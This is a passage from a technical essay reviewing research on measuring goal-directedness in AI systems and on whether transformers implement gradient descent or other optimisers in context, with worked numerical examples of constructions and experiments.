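This deals with the trivial objective without measuring the length of anything. A program that always prints the letter A maximises a score that rewards printing A, but it isn't an agent, because it would keep printing A whatever its output was connected to. Nostalgebraist wanted an optimiser to be able to take on a different objective, and Kenton and colleagues test for a similar ability without needing access to the weights. Their test requires experiments, because watching a system in one unchanging world doesn't show what it would do in another.

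The same experiments can separate ends from means. The mouse on ice responds to changes in how slippery the ice is, but it stops responding if the experimenters make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. This shows that the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. But if the experimenters leave the cheese out of their model, the procedure labels the position itself as the mouse's goal. MacDermott and colleagues also object that someone has to mark in advance which variables are "mechanisms", the rules that determine how other variables respond. The procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only if these variables are marked.

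MacDermott and colleagues' score has a weakness that Kenton and colleagues avoid. It describes behaviour only in the circumstances where someone measured that behaviour, and a goal that predicts well there may predict badly elsewhere. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads them into different parts of the world. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring the score under interventions might fix this, but they left that to future work.

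### Do language models use the abilities they have?

If a model fails at a task, it may lack the ability or it may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by defining goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of the model's abilities − random performance)

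Suppose that stacking two random blocks gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and that a model measures blocks well enough to reach 17.5 cm but builds towers of 17 cm. It gains 2 cm out of a possible 2.5 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.8. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

The tasks used three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks and could measure each block any number of times. Each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so repeated measurements helped. Everitt and colleagues recorded the model's errors in a separate task, where it only had to estimate one block's height. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which a builder with the same errors chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks asked for two towers of nearly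 equal height. Some versions of these added a 20% chance that an action would go wrong and a 20% chance that a distracting Wikipedia passage would appear.

They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, all since superseded. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with small shortfalls on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring the heights was only a step towards building a tower. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. The length of the conversation didn't explain the decline. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of what its measuring skill allowed.

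The models came out in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score captures something stable about them, though it is harder to say what. Everitt and colleagues measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and they note that training may also have taught the models to keep their answers short. A model that fully optimises a mixture of tall towers and short answers would get the same low score as one that only weakly optimises tall towers. A high score would not reveal the machinery either, since a model could earn it with rules of thumb.

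Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a similar ambiguity in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. They asked it to walk through small mazes to a goal square. Some mazes had a door that it needed a key to open, and it always succeeded in these. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17%. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key. Assuming that the model wants to reach the goal square predicts nearly all its moves, and assuming that it also likes keys would predict a few more. But the moves towards the key might equally come from a habit learned on puzzles where keys matter.

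### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They support this with a series of changes to the mouse example:

- There is no cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that searches for it looks the same as one that wanders.
- A stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so its behaviour is as good as any behaviour open to it.
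- A black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes.
- A second mouse arrives, and each mouse's best move depends on the other's. The causal diagram now contains a loop, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

MacDermott and colleagues' score is 0 in the first three cases, because nothing the mouse or stone does affects the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in those cases, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. That is correct, but MacDermott and colleagues had already described their score as a measure of evidence, and a mouse's behaviour in a world without cheese gives no evidence about whether it likes cheese. The black hole case is more awkward, because if the modeller records which side the mouse fell in from, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for wanting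 to enter from the left. The example with two mice shows that the calculation can become impractical, but not that there is no fact to calculate.

Their more fundamental objection is that the same behaviour fits many goals that differ only in detail. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat it now or just to have it. These are different objectives, but they all predict the same run through the maze. An experimenter can rule out some of them by swapping the cheese for another kind, but there will always be finer distinctions that no experiment so far has tested.

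Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Orseau and colleagues would have little reason to object, since they call their own definition relative. But a relative measurement need not be arbitrary. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, and people who agree on that will get the same number. Similarly, observers who agree on the variables, the candidate goals and the description language will agree on the score. The score doesn't justify those choices, so it can't settle an argument between people who define "optimiser" differently.

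*Agents and Devices* and its successors infer goals from behaviour, but Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) for training classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a model's internal states. To test whether goals can be read from a network's weights, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. The data for the two tasks came from bell-shaped distributions with different means and spreads. They then trained linear and non-linear probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for a reliable estimate, the probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

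This test is too simple to support such a general conclusion. A network's weights determine everything it does, so anyone who has them can run the network on samples from both tasks and see which it sorts better, unless it sorts both equally well. The probes' failure to extract this information from a raw list of weights doesn't show that it was absent. In a network with several matrices, very different weights can produce identical outputs, as with the attention layers that von Oswald and colleagues had to rescale before averaging. Sorting points into two groups is also a weak example of having a goal.

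The experiment also provides little evidence about probes that read activations while a network works on a problem. Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map of the maze, including the goal's location, from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B. That map is information about the task, and showing that the model uses it as an objective would take further work.

### An optimiser that nobody would miss

Filan's bottle cap was a counterexample to an older behavioural test, under which a system is an optimiser if some quantity ends up much higher than it would without the system. His liver is another counterexample. By this test it optimises his bank balance, since he would earn nothing without it.

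Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* shows that the test also fails in the other direction. It adapts a thought experiment from moral philosophy, in which Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. She seems responsible, although she could not have done otherwise. In Filan's version, he is playing Go, imagining the results of various moves and choosing those that make him more likely to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him and will take over if he vanishes or starts to play very badly. Removing Filan would therefore make his side more likely to win, or make no difference if the substitute were exactly as good as he is, yet he is optimising his moves in both cases.

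Filan thinks Flint's definition handles the case, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent. The score of MacDermott and colleagues does not handle it, at least if we calculate it for the room as it really is. Suppose careful play wins 60% of games, while careless play brings in Shin and so wins 95%. A player who always plays carefully then chooses the option with the lower chance of winning. He gets the full score of 0.69 for that single choice, but in the same way as the mouse that always runs from cheese. With the optional minus sign, he counts as trying to lose.

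One commenter replied to Filan that we can still attribute a different goal to the player, such as winning by himself, as long as we allow only simple goals. The same commenter saw that this doesn't cover agents who are mistaken. Suppose Alice has spent her life in a room with a button, and people outside have given her every reason to believe that pressing it creates beautiful paintings. In fact it destroys them. She presses it regularly because she loves paintings, but an observer who looks only at the results would conclude that she wants to destroy them. To identify her goal, the observer has to know what she believes the button does.

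## Whether one network can run gradient descent on many losses

By 2026 researchers had described transformers that descend many losses besides the squared error. Whether this answers nostalgebraist's objection depends on the order of two phrases:

- For every loss, there is a network that descends it.
- There is a network that descends every loss it is given.

Nostalgebraist had already granted something close to "for every loss, there is a network" by supposing that someone could build layers for the absolute error. To meet the objection, the same weights have to work for every loss, with the loss given as an input. A network could also have a short list of losses built in and switch among them, as Chan's prompted circuit does, but it would handle only the losses on that list.

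The results also differ in whether researchers set the weights by hand or training found them.

### Building a chosen loss into the weights

For a linear model, the gradient of any loss is the average over the examples of x times the rate at which the loss changes with the prediction. This rate, or slope, is the miss for the squared error and the sign of the miss for the absolute error. A layer for a new loss therefore needs only a new slope function.

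Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, used this to build layers for a broad class of convex losses. Their attention heads replace the softmax with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Each token holds x, y and the current w, so a head's score can be any combination of the prediction wx, the label y and a constant. Each head applies ReLU to its combination and multiplies the result by x. Adding several heads together gives a slope made of straight pieces, and enough pieces can closely approximate any reasonably smooth slope.

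Writing u for the miss, the squared error needs two heads:

u = ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u)

The Huber loss, which statisticians use when they expect outliers, needs three. It grows with the square of the miss up to a threshold δ and in a straight line after that. Its slope is the miss, cut off at δ and −δ:

slope = ReLU(u + δ) − ReLU(u − δ) − δ

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), a learning rate of 0.25 and δ = 1, the misses at w = 0 are −2 and −3. The layer clips both to −1, so the gradient is −1.5 and w rises to 0.375. The misses are then −1.625 and −2.25, the gradient is again −1.5, and w rises to 0.75. Gradient descent on the absolute error would take the same two steps. The two methods differ only once a miss is smaller than 1 in absolute value.

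The theorem doesn't cover the absolute error, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 where the miss is zero and a sum of ReLUs can't jump. A Huber loss with a small threshold, rescaled so that its slope still reaches 1, closely approximates the absolute error. But the smaller the threshold, the higher the curvature near zero, and the smaller the learning rate the theorem requires.

Bai and colleagues proved that a network with one more layer than the number of steps can approximate gradient descent on any loss that meets their conditions. The error grows in proportion to the number of steps if the loss is convex, but can grow exponentially for other losses. For logistic regression, which predicts the probability that an example belongs to a class, their bound on the number of attention heads grows roughly a hundredfold for each tenfold reduction in error.

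In the theorem, the choice of network depends on the loss. The thresholds and coefficients that define the loss's slope are entries in the network's matrices, so a different loss requires different entries. The theorem is therefore a strong version of "for every loss, there is a network", and its proof constructs the network.

### Moving part of the loss into the prompt

The threshold δ could also be a number in the tokens instead of the weights, since an attention head can compute the Huber layer's wx − y + δ equally well either way. Bai and colleagues don't take this step, but it follows from their construction. A user could then change the loss of a frozen network by typing a different number. For the same two pairs at w = 0, the gradient would be −1.5 for δ = 1, −3.5 for δ = 2.5 and −4 for δ = 10. At δ = 10 nothing is cut off, so the loss is the ordinary squared error.

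This network would have a continuously adjustable setting where Chan's circuit had a choice of three. No value of that setting penalises overestimates more than underestimates. But with additional layers to multiply each straight piece of the slope by a coefficient from the prompt, the same weights could descend any loss whose slope can be built from those pieces. A single network could therefore in principle run gradient descent on a large family of losses, with the descent procedure in the weights and the loss specified in the prompt.

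### Running a program from the prompt

Giannou and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, go further and choose weights that make a transformer act as a small computer. Its input contains a whole program, along with data and space for intermediate results. The transformer carries out an instruction, writes the result into that space and receives its output as the next input. Bai and colleagues cite the paper for gradient descent on general losses, and for a program that trains a two-layer neural network by stochastic gradient descent.

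Someone could write a program for this machine that estimates the slope of a loss numerically and moves downhill, with the loss supplied as a replaceable subroutine. The same weights would then descend every loss that the machine has enough memory and precision to compute. Of the constructions here, this one comes closest to a single network that descends every loss it is given.

The programmable transformer satisfies nostalgebraist's criterion, but that hardly helps the case for calling it an optimiser. The same weights would run a program that adds two numbers, and if a user supplied only the formula 2.5w − 4 and a line that subtracts the result, the machine would take fixed gradient steps. Its flexibility comes from the program, and we don't call a laptop an optimiser just because it can run one. The criterion therefore needs a further condition, that the network itself contains the descent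 procedure and gets only the loss from outside. The programmable transformer doesn't meet that condition, while the Huber network with δ in its prompt meets it for a small family of losses.

The programmable transformer also requires an exact input format, a loop that feeds the output back in as input, and weights that work together like the parts of a processor. Giannou and colleagues set those weights by hand, so their result is no evidence that training on examples would produce anything similar.

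### Choosing among built-in algorithms

Bai and colleagues also constructed networks that contain several learning algorithms and select between them based on the examples in the prompt, without any instruction about which to use.

One version runs each algorithm on part of the examples, measures the errors on the rest, and uses the algorithm with the lowest error, or an average of those with nearly the lowest error. The main case is ridge regression, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)w² to the squared error to discourage large weights. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), ridge regression gives w = 4/(2.5 + λ). At x = 3, it predicts 4.8 with λ = 0 and about 3.43 with λ = 1. If the held-back example is (3, 4), the squared errors are 0.64 for λ = 0 and about 0.33 for λ = 1, so the network uses λ = 1. If it is (3, 5), the network uses λ = 0.

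Different values of λ define different objectives, so this network does change its objective to suit the data. But it contains a separate copy of the procedure for each λ, and it always compares the results by their squared error on the held-back examples. Nostalgebraist's complaint that the loss is fixed would apply both to that comparison and to the loss for each λ.

The other version inspects the data before it learns anything. A single attention layer with six heads measures how many of the labels are 0 or 1. If all of them are, the network performs logistic regression, and if the labels vary continuously, it almost always performs least squares. One set of weights therefore covers two quite different losses, but the type of label determines which one applies, so a user could not get a squared-error fit to labels of 0 and 1.

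### Other losses and other updates

Later papers extend the match between attention and gradient descent to new problems. They differ in how much of the loss is encoded in the weights and in whether the result came from training.

Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, replace the weight w with a whole function f, which need not be a straight line. Each step changes the prediction at a query q by

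r × the sum over all pairs of (y − f(x)) × K(x, q)

where r is a step size and K, called a kernel, measures how similar two inputs are. If K is x × q, this is the familiar step for a straight line. If K is e^(−(x − q)²), a query at 3 receives 37% of the correction at x = 2 but only 2% of the correction at x = 1, so the function can bend. The attention layer's non-linearity determines K, and predictions are best when it matches the process that generated the data. Cheng and colleagues report that training consistently found the weights they had constructed. The loss is still the squared error, and doubling all the labels still doubles the prediction. These networks search a larger space of functions with the same objective as before.

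*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) studies classification with a different loss, cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives the correct class a low probability. It shows that a linear attention layer can take one gradient step on this loss from zero weights, and that trained single layers behave accordingly. But the layer computes the same sum for this step, each label times x times the query, as for the first squared-error step. Starting from zero weights, the two losses give final scores that differ only by a constant equal for all classes, which the softmax removes when it turns the scores into probabilities. One attention layer can therefore be described equally well as descending either loss.

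Cross-entropy and squared error would give different updates at a second step. Suppose an example belongs to class A and the scores are 3 for A and 0 for B. The probability of A is then about 0.95, so cross-entropy pushes A's score up slightly, by an amount proportional to 0.05. Squared error treats 3 as an overshoot of the target, 1, and pushes the score down by an amount proportional to 2. The need for a second step to distinguish the losses weakens any claim that a one-layer network represents its loss. Even after reading the attention matrices, one has to look at how the outputs are used, and sometimes at further layers, to identify the loss.

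In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, Zhang and Cao (2026) found a loss whose normalised gradient uses exactly the weights that a standard softmax computes. Each label y is 1 or −1, z is y times the input x, and the loss on an example is e^(−wz), which is small when the example is well on the correct side of the boundary. The gradient weights each z by its own loss. Normalising the gradient means dividing it by the average loss, which makes the weights add up to one, as in a softmax. With two examples, z = 1 and z = 2, a start at w = 0 and a learning rate of 1, the weights are equal at the first step and w moves to 1.5. At the next step the weights are about 0.82 and 0.18, so the example nearer the boundary gets more weight, and w increases by about 1.18.

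A single softmax head does this without any approximation error, whereas the ReLU construction of Bai and colleagues needed many heads. But the loss now depends on the architecture. Softmax and this loss are both built from exponentials, so a different loss would generally require something other than softmax.

Zhang and Cao also proved that training produces such a layer, but their set-up limits what this shows. They trained the layer to reproduce one ordinary gradient step on the same loss, and it converged to the normalised step. They take this as a sign that transformers may learn mechanisms that differ from the algorithm used to supervise them. But a softmax head returns a weighted average, so it could not have matched an ordinary gradient step, which shrinks as the loss falls. The targets also contained the gradient of the loss, so the result does not show that the layer would have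 come to use that loss if trained to classify. Their deeper network applies this one trained layer repeatedly.

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) gives better training evidence. In its sequences, each token depends on just one of the last few tokens, and mixture weights determine how often that is the previous token, the one before it, and so on. The mixture weights are new for every sequence, but the table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance that one token leads to another, stays the same. The network has to infer the mixture weights that make the observed sequence likely.

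An ordinary gradient step could make a mixture weight negative. Mirror descent avoids this by multiplying each weight by an exponential factor and then rescaling the weights to add up to one. In the construction, the first layer estimates which earlier token was responsible for each new one, the second averages these estimates, and the third applies a softmax to the averages. If the averages for two positions are 0.8 and 0.2 and the scaled learning rate is 2, the mixture weights go from 0.5 and 0.5 to about 0.77 and 0.23.

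D'Angelo and Flammarion then trained three-layer transformers for 500,000 steps to predict the last token, without using gradient steps as targets. The trained networks' attention patterns closely matched the construction, and the first layer had learned the transition table. Five-layer networks were about as accurate as two steps of mirror descent, but D'Angelo and Flammarion don't claim that those networks take two steps.

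The transition table is part of the loss here, since it determines how likely a sequence is for any given mixture weights. The table is in the network's weights, so the network would still use it to evaluate a sequence generated from a different table.

*Provable Optimal Transport with Transformers* (Daneshmand, 2024) proves that one set of weights can approximately solve optimal transport for any number of points. The result therefore generalises across problem sizes, not across different losses. Optimal transport is the problem of pairing two sets of points at the lowest total cost, and sorting a list is a special case. The proof relies on an engineered prompt whose extra columns hold intermediate results and statistics about the points. These columns are essential to the procedure, but they don't specify an objective, and the network always descends the same one. In an experiment, a 20-layer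 network trained to sort lists of 7 numbers also gave a good approximation for lists of 8 and 9. Networks trained without the extra columns did much worse.

| Procedure | Where the loss is | What the input can change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on a chosen convex loss | weights | examples | construction |
| Selection among built-in algorithms | weights, with one procedure per option | examples, and through them the option | construction; trained networks perform similarly |
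| Functional gradient descent | weights, with the kernel in the architecture | examples | construction; training found it |
| Normalised gradient descent | softmax and weights | examples | construction; training found one step when given gradient steps to copy |
| Mirror descent | weights, including the transition table | sequence | construction; training found one step |
| Optimal transport | weights | points and their number | construction; a trained network sorts approximately |
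| Program in a looped transformer | prompt | the whole procedure | construction |

### Layers that minimise a loss by design

A designer can also build an optimiser into the architecture and let training determine how the network uses it. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) does this in a language model by replacing ordinary attention with "Mesa layers". Each Mesa layer solves a regression problem over the text so far, finding the linear map from keys to values that minimises squared error plus a penalty on large maps. It then applies that map to the query.

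With keys 1 and 2, values 2 and 3, and a penalty strength of 1, the best map multiplies by 8/(5 + 1), or about 1.33, so a query of 3 gives 4. As the penalty approaches zero, the prediction approaches the least-squares value of 4.8. In the real layer, the keys and values are lists of numbers, and older pairs count for less. The network solves a new problem of this kind at every token. Models with this layer and up to a billion parameters predicted text better than transformers with the same base architecture, but were worse at recalling details from earlier in the text.

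Training sets the matrices that produce the keys, values and queries, so it determines what the layer predicts and from which inputs. It also affects how quickly old key-value pairs lose influence, but it cannot replace the squared error with another loss. To minimise the absolute error, a programmer would have to replace the solver, because that problem cannot be solved as a set of linear equations.

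Nostalgebraist's criterion therefore excludes the Mesa layer, as it does the 2022 regression networks. The behavioural view, however, counts the Mesa layer as an optimiser. Unlike a one-layer regression network, a Mesa layer reaches the minimum of its own objective to within the solver's tolerance, so we can predict its output almost perfectly by assuming that it minimises a penalised squared error.

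The 2019 definition gives an awkward answer, because whether the layer counts as an optimiser depends on its solver. The 2025 layer uses the conjugate gradient method, which iteratively improves an approximate solution and can stop sooner on easier problems. The 2024 version used a formula that updates the exact solution as each token arrives. Both have the same kind of objective, but only the conjugate gradient version looks like a search. If search is essential, a change made largely for speed and numerical stability turned the layer into an optimiser. Flint's test complicates this further, because the usual conjugate gradient method tracks the remaining error separately from its current answer. If someone altered only the answer partway through, the solver would not correct the change.

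"Mesa-optimiser" in its original sense is also a loose fit, because here people, not training, chose the optimiser and the form of its objective.

von Oswald and colleagues also show that several other recent layers follow from other losses. DeltaNet, for example, takes a gradient step on the squared error of the latest pair. Plain linear attention takes a step on a loss equal to minus the value times the map's output. Without forgetting, that loss is linear in the map and has no minimum, like the losses that Dherin and colleagues constructed. The Mesa layer has a better claim to the word "optimises", because its objective has a minimum that we can define without mentioning the layer, and the layer finds it.

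### Changing the objective of a trained network

The constructions leave open whether a trained network can adapt to a change of objective. Bai and colleagues trained transformers on linear problems with 20 unknown weights and random label noise with a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. The best method at each noise level is ridge regression, and with 20 examples the best penalties are 0.01 and 0.25 respectively. A single transformer trained on both levels came close to the lowest possible error on each, and did better across the two than ridge regression with any one penalty. Transformers trained on only one level did well on that level and worse on the other.

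They repeated this with a mixture of regression and classification. With 40 examples, a single transformer matched least squares on the regression problems and logistic regression on the classification problems. Again, transformers trained on only one kind of problem did worse on the other.

The noise experiment changes only the penalty on large weights, since squared error suits both noise levels. It may not involve a choice between algorithms either, because the best possible predictor for the mixture is a blend of ridge solutions, in proportions that depend on the examples, and a network could approximate that blend directly. The classification experiment does change the loss, but the network was trained on both tasks. The failures of networks trained on only one task suggest that it learned two procedures, not a way of working out the loss for a new kind of data. Bai and colleagues also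 proved that a network with the lowest training error would predict about as well as their constructions, but a guarantee about accuracy doesn't establish which algorithm the network uses.

A more direct test would change the distribution of the noise. If the noise is Gaussian, the bell-shaped kind in which large errors are very rare, the line that makes the data most probable is the one with the lowest squared error. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common, it is the line with the lowest absolute error. A researcher could train one network on both, with enough examples in each sequence to show which noise is present, and then slightly change the label of a point far from the line. The prediction should shift in proportion to the change in the Gaussian sequences and hardly at all in the Laplace ones. (The match with absolute error would be imperfect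 even for an ideal network. If training scores predictions by their squared error, the best prediction is an average over all the plausible lines.)

A network with two memorised formulas and a switch would pass that test. To rule it out, the researcher needs a loss that was absent from training and whose answer lies outside the range of answers for the training losses. For waiting times of 2, 3, 4 and 31 minutes, the best guess is about 14.4 if the penalty is the fourth power of the error. Any blend of the answers for absolute and squared error lies between 3 and 10, so it can't produce 14.4.

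Changing the noise would change the examples as well as the loss, so it would be better to state the loss separately. The prompt could list the penalties for errors of various sizes, then give the examples. A researcher could draw a new list of penalties for every sequence and train the network to give the prediction of the line with the lowest total penalty. This could rule out memorised losses, much as Garg and colleagues ruled out memorised functions. The test would keep the examples fixed and change only the list, including to loss shapes that never occurred in training. Success would be good evidence that one network can minimise many losses, but it would not show that the network uses gradient descent, since a network that compared many candidate lines and kept the best would give the same answers.

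## What behaviour shows about the algorithm a model uses

Even when the loss is fixed, several algorithms can produce the same prediction. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), one gradient step from w = 0 at a learning rate of 0.25 gives w = 1. Ridge regression with a penalty strength of 1.5 also gives w = 1, since 4/(2.5 + 1.5) = 1.

Changing the labels won't distinguish these two methods, because both multiply the average of xy by a number that doesn't depend on the labels, and for these inputs that number is 0.25 for both. But if we double the inputs, the gradient step gives w = 2 and ridge regression gives about 0.70. At the doubled query, x = 6, they predict 12 and about 4.2. An experimenter who wants to identify an algorithm from its outputs therefore has to find inputs for which the candidates give different predictions.

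### Rivals that fit the same data

Sometimes no input distinguishes one algorithm from another. A Bayesian predictor averages over all possible lines, giving more weight to those that fit the examples and were common to begin with. If the true weights and the noise both follow normal distributions, this average is exactly the ridge prediction, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. A program that averaged over lines and a program that used the ridge formula would then give the same output on every input.

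Ridge regression and the Bayesian average give different predictions for other task distributions. If every task has w = 1 or w = 2, the Bayesian average of w stays between 1 and 2 even when the examples lie on y = 5x, while ridge regression follows the examples. *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) compared a transformer with the Bayesian average on tasks whose true weights come from a fixed set. The two behaved similarly when the researchers changed how the weights were distributed. The transformer also performed well under moderate rescaling of the inputs, such as halving or doubling, but not under much larger changes, and the Bayesian average was less sensitive to rescaling. So the transformer had learned something that agrees with the Bayesian average over a limited range.

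Rescaling also shows that the trained layer in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* doesn't run least squares, although its predictions can look similar.

Other networks seem to use a direct formula. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a small transformer trained to output the least-squares answer. It mainly used layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the numbers in a token, to calculate the answer without taking steps. The fit was better than this mechanism alone could explain, so the researchers suspect that the network contains another solver. The algorithm may also depend on the network's size. According to Shen and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues found that small transformers behaved like gradient descent and larger ones like the Bayes-optimal predictor.

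### Rates of improvement across layers

If a network works in steps, its intermediate predictions reveal more about its algorithm than its final answer does. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses these predictions to argue that transformers implement a second-order method rather than gradient descent. A second-order method uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

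The method they studied most closely, Iterative Newton, repeatedly improves an estimate of the inverse of the curvature. With a single weight, let S be the sum of the squares of x, which is 5 for our pairs, and let M be the current estimate of 1/S. Each update replaces M with

2M − M × S × M

and w is M times the sum of xy, which is 8. If M starts at 0.1, it goes to 0.15, then 0.1875, and approaches 0.2. The table compares this with gradient descent from w = 0 at a learning rate of 0.2.

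| Newton updates | Gradient steps that give the same w | w | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.594 | 4.78 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.59998 | 4.7999 |

Gradient descent also produces every value of w that Newton's method produces here, so no single prediction identifies the method. The number of updates between values distinguishes them. Each gradient step halves the remaining error, while each Newton update squares the fraction of the original error that remains, taking it from a half to a quarter to a sixteenth. Once both methods have converged, they predict 4.8, and their predictions no longer distinguish them.

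Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with softmax attention on the 20-weight regression problems of Garg and colleagues. They then froze it and trained a new readout for each layer, to turn that layer's activations into predictions. For each layer, they looked for the number of Newton updates or gradient steps whose errors were most similar. (This requires access to the activations, so the evidence isn't purely behavioural, but the comparison is still between predictions.)

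Between layers 3 and 9, each layer matched about three more Newton updates than the layer before. The number of gradient steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers had more or less reached the least-squares answer, where the two methods give the same result.

A second experiment used data on which gradient descent is slow. The inputs had a variance of 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half, and the researchers chose the directions at random for each sequence, so the network couldn't store a correction for them in its weights. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. The transformer still performed like 21 Newton updates, as it had when all the variances were equal.

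This is strong evidence that the network was not taking one plain gradient step per layer, but much weaker evidence that it was using Newton's method in particular. Fu and colleagues found that BFGS, another second-order method, also kept pace with the layers, and they claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. They also proved that a transformer can run Iterative Newton with one update per layer and eight extra layers. But a 12-layer network built that way could run only four updates, and the 12-layer network they tested matched 21, so it must be doing something else.

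The comparison also leaves out modified forms of gradient descent, such as GD++, which evens out the curvature as it runs. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that later researchers found a variant of gradient descent that mimics Iterative Newton and reaches second-order rates. The rates therefore rule out plain gradient steps, but not modified ones.

Which of these is right matters little to the dispute about the word "optimiser". A Newton-type method still improves w in stages, as defenders of the word want, and still has the squared error built in, which was nostalgebraist's objection.

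### Outside the training range

When gradient descent runs on noiseless data, more steps keep reducing the error, and the size of the labels doesn't matter much. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, tested standard transformers for both properties, using problems with 20 examples and 5 unknown weights.

In trained networks with up to 64 layers, extra layers at first reduced the error faster than extra gradient steps would have. But the gains levelled off, with very little difference between 32 and 64 layers. The networks' best squared error was about 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent went on to reach an error almost a million times smaller.

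When a 12-layer transformer was given labels ten times larger than those in training, its squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸. The prediction from a fixed number of gradient steps starting at zero is linear in the labels, so labels ten times larger could raise its squared error by a factor of only 100. In the experiment, gradient descent stayed about as precise as before.

A network that fails outside its training range may still be using gradient descent. The one-layer networks of von Oswald and colleagues failed there, just as the gradient step did. The networks that Liu and colleagues tested, however, failed where gradient descent works.

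The softmax may be part of the reason. A gradient step has to multiply numbers from the examples together, and Liu and colleagues proved that a single softmax attention head cannot do this exactly for all inputs. A softmax transformer may therefore approximate the products well enough for the numbers in its training data but badly for others. Networks without a softmax came close to the precision limit of the computer's number format, but only after being trained specifically to reproduce gradient steps.

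*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar collapse in a ten-dimensional nonlinear problem when the researchers enlarged the outputs or widened the range of the inputs. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a further study, which attributed the failures to memorisation. Memorisation is too broad a term for these failures. Garg and colleagues trained a network on only 10,000 different linear functions, and it did about as well as before, although the best match among those functions would have left an error of about 0.5. A network can compute its answers from the examples, as theirs did, and still use a method that works only for numbers of about the size used in training.

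### Attention as a weight update

Whether GPT-style language models learn from examples by gradient descent is a separate question. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that they do. They called language models "meta-optimizers" and in-context learning "implicit finetuning". (To fine-tune a model is to train it further on a particular task.)

Their argument starts by regrouping a sum. For each example in the prompt, linear attention multiplies the value by the key and the query. The query is the same in every term, so we can take it outside:

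(the sum over all examples of value × key) × query

With keys 1 and 2, values 2 and 3 and a query of 3, the sum in brackets is 8 and the output is 24. The examples have the same effect on the output as adding 8 to a weight that multiplies the query. Gradient descent also changes a linear layer's weights by a sum of products, each of an input and an error signal. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the values as "meta-gradients", which the model computes from the examples and applies to itself.

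The regrouping works for any keys and values, whatever the model has learned. If a layer with random weights produced the values 7 and −5, the sum in brackets would be −3, and this would count as a weight update too. In an actual gradient step, the error signals are the derivatives of a loss. The values in the regrouping don't have to be the derivatives of anything, although we can make up a loss afterwards to fit them, as with the linear losses of Dherin and colleagues.

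The rewriting also omits the softmax. In a real language model, the weight each example receives depends on the query through the softmax, so in general no single change to a weight matrix reproduces the layer's output for every query. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may work in a more complex way.

Dai and colleagues' claim differs from the one about regression networks. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that the regression research concerns the gradient of a small function, such as y = wx, which the transformer represents in its activations. Dai and colleagues' claim concerns the gradient of the transformer's own weights, which is much more complicated. Evidence against this stronger claim therefore does not count against the result of von Oswald and colleagues.

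### Similarity scores and their baselines

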